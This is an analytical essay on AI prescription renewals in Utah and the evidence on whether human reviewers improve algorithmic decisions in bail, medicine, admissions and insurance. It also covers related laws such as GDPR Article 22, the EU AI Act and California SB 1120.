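The 91% approval rate is a better guide than the 97%, because second doctors saw only the cases that the first had questioned. They could raise the rate but never lower it, and they might have questioned some of the 655 approvals if they had seen them. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from the information that the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about an ulcer, they might not have known there was one.

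Doctors agreed with the chatbot's caution in 69% of the cases it escalated for clinical reasons, and thought it overcautious in the other 31%. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would please patients and save the company money, but unless the chatbot also got better at judging which cases to escalate, it would approve more of the wrong ones too.

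In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had also sent the office its own analyses of cases in which doctors and the chatbot disagreed, and had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate" risk. These findings are reassuring but can't rule out rare harms. If 250 patients used the chatbot and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, because even at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none of the 250 would be seriously harmed. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm about 1,200 people.

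The office also acknowledged it had no robust evidence of benefit. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. If so, refusing a safe renewal can be as harmful as approving a dangerous one, and the licensing board ignored this in its letter. But Pavelle's 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a chatbot won't lower the price.

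Doctronic has accepted more measurement of its performance than the board has. It must report agreement rates to the state every month, along with any complaints or harm it learns of. The results the state published in May show that Doctronic's own doctors questioned 9% of recommendations. The company also plans to publish peer-reviewed studies, and the state has begun an independent review. But neither the company nor the state has made clear what result would stop the pilot. The agreement lists how often doctors concur with the AI as a benchmark for the first phase, but sets no minimum. Fierce Healthcare also describes weaker checks in the second phase than the agreement does, covering 10% of cases instead of all of them.

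According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, a doctor still had to approve every Doctronic renewal in October. Utah has allowed other companies to go further. Nolla Health, for example, uses an AI system that can write initial prescriptions for acne treatments, which doctors also check for now. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four such pilots. Good results from renewals would be weak support for initial prescriptions, for the same reason that urgent-care results were weak support for renewals.

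### What the doctors' organisations want

The best performance-based case against the pilot came from the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students. Writing to the licensing board in June, it argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the chatbot is safe to work without a doctor. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the chatbot misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. Its members have much the same stake as the board's members, but researchers could carry out every study it asked for.

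The college also asked for less than the board. It wanted the state to keep the pilot from moving to autonomous renewals until the evidence was clear, but didn't ask for the pilot to be stopped. It also asked for "appropriate physician oversight". The college's position is open to evidence if occasional checks would meet this condition. But if a doctor must approve each renewal, no study could persuade the college to accept autonomous renewals, because the condition itself rules them out.

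The letter is also one-sided about the pilot's results. The college took the renewals that doctors questioned as a sign that doctors must stay involved. But in most of those cases the second doctor disagreed with the first, so the figures are also evidence that doctors are inconsistent. The college didn't suggest testing doctors' own renewals for missed problems.

The position of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation involved, has been harder to classify. In January its chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune that "accuracy claims do not replace clinical judgment". Taken literally, this means that no result could change his mind. He also argued that even a small error rate can harm many people at scale, which is true, but equally true of doctors' errors across a whole country. He later worried about a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic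 tests, as quoted in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*. A state with that worry could forbid AI from ordering tests and still allow refills.

TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth in policies* describes policies on two uses of AI that the AMA adopted at its 2026 annual meeting. The AMA wants standards of evidence and regular audits for tools that help doctors make clinical decisions. It opposes any use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review when insurers decide on coverage.

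The two policies look like a double standard, because good audit results could justify a tool that doctors use but not one that replaces an insurer's reviewing physician. They also closely match doctors' financial interests, since a clinical tool leaves the doctor in charge, while an insurer's refusal can cost the doctor a fee. But patients also lose when an insurer wrongly refuses treatment, and the AMA has good reason to put less trust in tools used by insurers that save money on each refusal. Whyte's demand that insurers reveal what evidence their tools use is strong, because the disclosure would show whether a tool is good or bad.

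In a survey that the American Medical Association (2026) published in March, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work, mostly to summarise research and write up notes, and more than three-quarters thought it improved their ability to care for patients. Nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results. So doctors tend to welcome AI as a tool for their own work but resist it when it bypasses them. Self-interest would predict this pattern, but so would a sincere belief in medical training, and the survey can't separate the two.

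To tell a performance-based case from an interested one, one would look for an instance in which the AMA backed a system because it performed better than doctors, even though it took work from them. The AMA hasn't yet done so, but it has begun to say that it might. In a framework they wrote in September, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society state that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

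On 13 October the AMA went further with a second framework, for AI that carries out clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA declared that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". It wants clinicians to ask what an AI system does, what evidence shows it can do that, what it may do unsupervised and who is responsible for the results. Oversight could then change as the evidence changes.

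This is a significant concession from an organisation whose chief executive said in January that accuracy claims could not replace judgement. It runs against doctors' financial interest, so by the arithmetic above it deserves more weight than another warning would. However, the framework is voluntary, and a principle without figures is easy to announce. The AMA could make the principle credible by saying what results would persuade it to let a chatbot renew blood pressure drugs unsupervised.

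The AMA, the American College of Physicians and four other doctors' organisations issued a joint statement around the start of October, between the two frameworks. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that they objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than doctors, or that doctors can't be trusted to decide without consulting it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust".

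The statement makes almost no performance-based case. It names no task on which doctors do better and no study that would show it. An organisation protecting its members' status would have written much the same thing whether AI was excellent or useless. Having six signatories rather than one adds little, because all six organisations represent doctors. However, the statement did not propose a ban, and the claims that provoked it were no better supported.

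The day before, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A manager at OpenAI told the same conference that failing to get an AI second opinion was malpractice. OpenAI was among the AI companies that had helped to pay for the conference, and it would gain if every doctor felt obliged to consult its product. Kennedy did give one testable reason, which was that a doctor with six minutes can't read a patient's record that may run to a thousand pages. A trial could show whether doctors who get an AI summary of the record make fewer mistakes.

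The same month, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others had argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone was likely to do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors with or without AI. Khosla's firm invests in technology, and a co-author runs a health AI company. Whyte's criticism went beyond these interests. He objected that some of the studies they relied on were simulations rather than blinded experiments, an objection readers can check.

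### When the objection is about values

Some people object to the pilot because they think a patient is entitled to a human decision, however well the chatbot performs. Because this objection rests on a value, it shouldn't be rejected just because they name no result that would change their minds. It is more useful to ask whether patients share the value, whether the proposed remedy serves it, and whether the people making the objection uphold it even when that is to their disadvantage. For example, a doctor who says the human relationship is essential but renews prescriptions without speaking to the patient doesn't seem to value it very highly.

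The timing of an appeal to values also matters. If a speaker predicts that the chatbot will be dangerous and starts talking about dignity only after it turns out to be safe, the new argument may still be sound, but the speaker should admit that the original prediction was wrong.

In Utah the argument from dignity is fairly weak, because patients choose to use the chatbot and can ask for a doctor at any point. The argument from accountability is stronger. Smith has asked who would be liable if a refill harmed someone. Under the agreement, an injured patient can still sue Doctronic, which says it carries malpractice insurance for the AI. But the state has promised not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI decided. So however high the agreement rate, a patient could be compensated without any doctor having to answer to the licensing authorities for the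 decision.

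## Does human review make algorithmic decisions better?

The doctors who reviewed the Utah chatbot's renewals questioned 9% of them. That figure doesn't show whether the reviews protected anyone, because the doctors may have caught dangerous renewals or held up safe ones. To find out what a reviewer adds, researchers have to compare an algorithm's decisions with the final decisions when a person can change them.

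### The missing comparison

Many trials compare experts who are given an algorithm with experts who are not. If those with the algorithm do better, it has helped them, but it might have done better still on its own. These trials therefore don't show whether human review improves the algorithm's decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people used AI advice to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify pictures of birds. The advice was equally accurate for both tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its last two columns give the gains in percentage points.

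| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using the AI | Gain over people alone | Gain over AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

People made the AI's answers about hotel reviews worse. Without the AI-alone figures, both tasks would have looked like successes, and the hotel reviews would have looked like the bigger one.

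*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* nevertheless argues that researchers should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, because regulators require human oversight and doctors use AI as an aid. This is the right comparison for a hospital that must leave decisions to a doctor and is considering buying the software. But it can't justify requiring human oversight, because both groups include a doctor.

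### Experiments that tested all three

Vaccaro and colleagues gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people using AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the people who most need the AI's help are the least able to tell when it is right. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence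 level made no reliable difference.

The better of the two is a demanding standard because an organisation may not know in advance which one will perform better. Results also varied widely between experiments, many of which used students or online workers. The newest experiments appeared in mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Human Development reanalysis of the same studies, attributes the poor results to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since someone who has seen an AI's mistakes over 500 cases should know better when to trust it than someone who has just started using it. But many real reviewers, such as parole boards, get little feedback to learn from.

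### Bail judges and a points table

The most informative study of reviewers at work, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), compared 62 bail judges with a tool much like the clerk's table. The judges worked in a large city on the American east coast and decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for facts such as age, previous convictions and pending charges, then scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and separately for the risk of missing court. It recommended jail for anyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. The judges could overrule it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

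A judge may overrule the tool simply because she is more lenient than its designers. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so the selective labels problem arose again. The researchers addressed this by using the results of lenient judges, some of whom released nearly everyone with a low or middling score. The comparison was fair because the court's rota assigned defendants to judges largely by chance.

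An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. Following the tool would have prevented about 300 such cases a year without jailing more people. The 90% figure appears in both the working paper and the later journal version.

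Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This estimate is much less certain, because the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. They also estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. That would mean the judges tended to jail the safer defendants, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

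The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it scored. The researchers therefore think these judges made better use of information the tool did not use. The report each judge received included some of this information, such as signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting cash bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, which predicted little.

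Experience on the bench made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of .64, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. But most judges had too few cases for the researchers to reliably identify the best 10%, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the tool would struggle to pick them.

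These judges had little chance to learn about a defendant in person. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Harris's parole board spends longer on each case and has an interviewer's notes, so it might do better, but the extra time and information might also lead it to more wrong decisions.

### Hiring managers and radiologists

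In hiring, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that had begun to use a job test to rate applicants for low-skilled service work. Angelova and colleagues report that managers who often overruled the test's recommendations made worse hires than managers who rarely did. The main measure was how long new employees stayed, which is only part of what a manager wants. The comparison is good evidence that the typical override did harm, but a few managers may still have had a talent for overruling the test, like the best bail judges.

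Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, seeing an algorithm's predictions didn't make the radiologists more likely to reach the right decision on average, unless they also had contextual information about the case. Agarwal's team attributed this partly to radiologists treating the algorithm's prediction and their own reading as separate pieces of evidence, although both came largely from the same image. A parole board would make the same mistake if it counted Harris's criminal record once in the table's score and again when it read his file.

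### Doctors and language models

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most studies reported that AI helped doctors, though they usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

Studies that also test AI alone are less encouraging. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an analysis of 52 studies found that clinicians using AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that clinicians using a language model didn't always beat the model alone. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for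 diagnostic reasoning, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Such experiments use written cases, which suit a language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial with real patients, run between April and July 2025 at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without an AI tool. The tool read the officers' notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. According to Michigan Public (2026), it ran on GPT-4o, as MIRA did. In this trial the AI reviewed the officers' work, and the officers decided whether to take its advice.

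Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could be anywhere from 13 prevented to one caused. The tool did improve the officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. In an earlier study at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, which may be why fewer errors didn't clearly lead to fewer failures.

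The trial had no AI-alone group, which would hardly have been possible because somebody had to examine the patients and write the notes. But it provides some evidence about how well the officers used their discretion. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 of the 1,000.

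At least 521 of the 805 decisions to ignore some or all of the advice were unjustified in the panel's view, even if all 195 officers who followed it fully were wrong to do so. This suggests the officers' discretion did more harm than good in these cases. However, the panel judged the decisions rather than their results, and may not have known what an officer saw in the room or what a patient could afford.

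### One radiologist or two

Breast screening provides better evidence of benefits to patients. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this method or to one in which software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also gave the radiologists advice on the mammograms they were reading, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

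Radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In the newest results, the software group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screenings, though the difference could be due to chance. The share of all cancers that screening caught was 6.7 percentage points higher with the software, and screening was equally good at clearing women who had none. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women that found false alarms in 1.5% of each group.

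This is a strong case for the software, and it suggests that most scans don't need a second radiologist. But MASAI can't show what the first radiologist contributes, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The trial also removed the second radiologist from most scans at the same time as it added the software's advice, so the second radiologists may have been contributing little, or the advice may have replaced what they contributed.

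Other studies suggest that the software alone could match or outperform radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI scored 87% and radiologists 81% when they read the same test collections of mammograms. (Wong used the same score for Epic's sepsis model, and guessing would get 50% on it.) But AI did only about as well as radiologists' original readings from ordinary screenings. Radiologists may take more care, or have more information, when they read mammograms for an actual screening.

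MASAI used version 1.7 of its software, which is also no longer the newest. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5%. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers. A trial that let the software clear the lowest-scoring scans without any radiologist would show what the remaining reader adds when reading those scans.

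### Do admissions officers correct an arbitrary score?

Two equally good algorithms can give the same person different scores. A table built from last year's parolees might give Harris a risk of 40%, while one built from the last two years' parolees gives him 33%, low enough for him to be released. Defenders of human review hope experts will keep such arbitrary differences from deciding people's futures.

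*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions season. The researchers used two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. Both models used the same method and the same kinds of data, but one learned from one year of past decisions and the other from two. They were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores, on a 1-to-10 scale, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw.

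Among the applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the arbitrary differences had little effect on the officers' decisions, but that may be too confident. Only about 4.2% of these applicants got in, so the best estimate is a tenth more admissions, and the data are compatible with about a quarter more. However, the effect was no more consistent when the two scores were far apart, which is evidence against a large effect.

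Even if the true effect is zero, the officers may have ignored the scores rather than corrected for their errors. Lee and colleagues argue that the scores mattered, because applicants who were shown with higher scores got in more often. But the models predicted the officers' own habits, so those applicants would have got in more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. Ignoring the scores would have protected the officers from the algorithm's errors, but it would also have kept them from benefiting from its accuracy. We also can't tell from the study whether the officers chose well, since a university admits students for many reasons and has no single measure of success.

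### Needless overrides and automation bias

A reviewer can change a correct output or let a wrong one through. Most of the bail judges and hiring managers seem to have changed too many correct ones. Wrong outputs often get through because of automation bias, which means accepting an algorithm's output when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the board would show automation bias if the clerk mistakenly gave Harris a fourth point for breaking prison rules and the board accepted the total without comment, although the file in front of it recorded a clean year.

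Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

People may also fail to step in where they are needed most. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Working staff did better in a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline, where the software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They also had information about the family from the call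 and county records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

Efforts to stop reviewers from overriding good outputs can make them miss more bad ones, and vice versa. A court that tells its judges to trust the tool will prevent some needless overrides, but more of its judges will fail to notice when the tool has the wrong person's record. A manager can't tell which problem is present from how often reviewers overrule the algorithm. A reviewer who overrules 10% of outputs might be correcting the worst tenth, or spoiling good outputs while missing all the bad ones.

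### When reviewers help

The evidence from bail and from Vaccaro's experiments suggests that reviewers help when they are better than the algorithm at the task or have useful information that it lacks. They can also help when they are no better overall but make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which groups of several people and several AIs diagnosed written cases most accurately, because the people often got a case right when the AIs failed, and vice versa. The research didn't involve real patients, and it combined many opinions rather than giving one doctor a veto.

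Keeping the two judgements separate at first may help. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so they couldn't simply agree with it. If the AI rated the scan as risky enough, it went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone, but the first readings take just as much of their time, so it saves none of the work that MASAI saved.

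Another approach is to divide the task, giving the AI only the parts it does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this. The average result was slightly better than people or AI alone, but far too uncertain to rely on. Creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, also had better results than decisions did. People can improve parts of an AI's draft, whereas a judge must either release the defendant or not.

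Reviewers may improve decisions in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues on child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who chose which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. If the county had followed its algorithm alone, the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions narrowed it to 9%. But in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that bail judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so their discretion widened the racial gap.

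### What bad overrides reveal about motive

An expert whose overrides make decisions worse may have misjudged the cases, wanted to look skilled or avoid blame, or pursued an aim the algorithm ignores. All three can produce the same record of decisions, so a critic can't conclude from the bail results that the judges were protecting their status.

A common explanation for why reviewers depart from an algorithm's recommendations is that they have aims besides accurate prediction. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young offenders lighter sentences than the risk scores suggested. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but many people also consider it a reason for mercy. Someone who evaluated those judges only on reoffending would count their mercy as error.

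This explanation works less well for the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allowed them to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. To check whether the judges cared more about some risks than others, the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and found similar results each time. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the less accurate ones had not traded accuracy for fairness.

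That leaves mistakes and concern for reputation, which are harder to separate. After hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to jail other defendants, including low-risk ones. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreacting to a vivid but uninformative event. They may be right, but the judges might also have been worried about bad publicity, which would have led to the same decisions.

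Elections help researchers detect judges' concern for reputation because they change a judge's stake but not her skill or the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova and colleagues, 2024) found that judges in competitive races became much more likely to follow the tool's recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. They can't have become better at forecasting for just a few weeks, so their decisions must have depended partly on public scrutiny.

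Albright found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Protection from blame may also explain the size of this effect.

The judges in these findings agreed with an algorithm to protect themselves, whereas Weitzner's workers overruled one to look skilled. The findings about elections also don't support the idea that self-interest explains the judges' poor record. When the judges followed the tool more closely before an election, the rate of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed. Most overrides happened at other times, when the judges may simply have believed they were right.

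## When is a rule requiring human review justified?

Most of the bail judges did worse than the tool they could overrule, so a legislature can't assume that putting a person in charge of an algorithm will protect anyone. Many laws still require human review. Two European laws and one Californian law show how much these rules differ in who gets paid, who is protected and who is blamed.

### Three laws

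Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

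Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, explain that lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that someone has to invoke. A prohibition would require a bank to involve a person in every loan decision that no exception covers, whereas a right would let the bank automate those decisions until a customer objects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leans towards reading it as a prohibition. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, it tells the public that automated decisions are allowed only under the exceptions.

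In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the Council, which represents EU governments, seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026, but talks can't begin because Parliament has not adopted one (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). So the old wording still applies.

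Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't reserve the reviewing for any profession, so few people depend on it for fees. It protects the bank's customers and places the legal duty on the bank, not the clerk who reviews the scores. But it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the bank can claim that a clerk who approves a hundred scores an hour made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

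Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems and mostly concerns how companies design them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. EU legislators have postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

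The AI Act's article on human oversight sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and someone who knows about automation bias can still miss a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unequally between a system's maker and the organisation that uses it. The maker has a clear interest in this arrangement because it can sell a system with a stop button and a warning about over-reliance, then blame the customer's employee for not pressing the button if something goes wrong.

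Article 14 sets its strictest requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The waiver spares those agencies some work, but a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

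Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurer's software may not refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. When an insurer refuses treatment, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible. The state can inspect the software and fine the insurer.

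Doctors benefit from this law because insurers have to employ some of them as reviewers and others earn fees when insurers approve treatment. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that earns no fees from treatment, also supported it. Three insurers' associations asked for a change. The committee wrote that they objected to giving a professional final approval, but in their letter they objected more narrowly to a clause requiring the reviewer to work in the same or a similar specialty as the doctor who asked for the treatment, which they said would add costs. That clause would have meant more work for specialists, and the enacted law doesn't include it.

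California already allowed only licensed professionals to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, so SB 1120 mainly extended that rule to software. The rule protects patients from refusals that no clinician has considered. But the clinician works for the insurer, which saves money on each refusal whether a person or a program makes it.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 10,000 requests for treatment, and 5% of these recommendations are wrong. A doctor reviews them all and reverses 40% of the wrong ones, but also 3% of the correct ones. She therefore approves 200 of the 500 requests that should be approved, but also 285 that should be refused. With the 300 wrong refusals that remain, there are now 585 errors instead of 500, and the error rate has risen from 5% to 5.85%.

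In general, review changes the error rate by

(1 − e)f − ed

where e is the software's error rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if f is less than ed / (1 − e), which here is about 2.1%. Spoiling three correct refusals in 100 sounds careful, but there are 19 correct refusals for every wrong one.

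The table keeps d at 40% and f at 3% while the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Errors corrected per 10,000 cases | Correct outputs spoiled per 10,000 cases | Error rate after review | Highest f that adds no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 270 | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 200 | 285 | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 80 | 294 | 4.14% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 297 | 3.57% | 0.4% |

When the software is wrong 10% of the time, this doctor improves its decisions. When it is wrong 1% of the time, she more than triples the errors, and she would reduce them only if she wrongly overturned fewer than about one correct refusal in 250. She would probably also catch a smaller share of the errors, because a better system's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. A law that requires review indefinitely could therefore help patients when it passes but harm them five years later as the software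 improves, even if the same reviewers work just as carefully.

Reviewing fewer cases can solve much of the problem. Suppose half of the errors are in a tenth of the refusals, perhaps those in which the software is least confident, and the doctor reviews only that tenth. Of these 1,000 refusals, 250 are wrong. She corrects 100 of them and spoils about 22 of the other 750, so the overall error rate falls from 5% to about 4.2%. Her skill is the same as before, but one in four of the refusals she reviews is now wrong, instead of one in 20. This works only if somebody can identify the refusals most likely to be wrong. If she reviewed a random tenth, the error rate would rise slightly, to about 5.1%.

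Few patients would consider a wrong refusal and a needless approval equally bad, but counting errors gives them equal weight. Suppose a wrong refusal does $2,000 of harm if it stands, and a needless treatment wastes $500. Each review costs $20 of the doctor's time, and the delay costs the average patient $5. Reviewing all 10,000 refusals then prevents $400,000 of harm, but wastes $142,500 on needless treatments and costs $250,000 in time and delay. The net gain is $7,500, even though the number of errors has gone up. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth gains about $164,000. If the software's error rate fell to 2%, reviewing every refusal would lose $237,000.

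SB 1120 is sensible in this respect, because it keeps software from refusing treatment but doesn't expressly keep it from approving treatment. However, it reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed professional, so a court might decide that software can't approve treatment either. The law also limits delays, generally giving insurers five business days to decide, or 72 hours if the patient is in serious danger.

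All of these rates and costs are invented. The arguments that the Assembly committee quoted from doctors and insurers included no estimate of how often reviewers correct a wrong refusal or overturn a correct one. Without these estimates, nobody can tell whether SB 1120 reduces errors.

### Cover for the system, blame for the reviewer

Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, argues that review rules can do harm even if reviewers never make a decision worse (Green, 2021). He thinks people mostly can't provide the oversight these rules require, so the rules give the public unwarranted confidence in the systems. Vendors and government agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. For example, if somebody complains that Harris's points table is badly out of date, its supplier can reply that the parole board makes the final decision, which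 leaves nobody responsible for fixing the table.

Workload is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying, about how Google handles Gmail accounts, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

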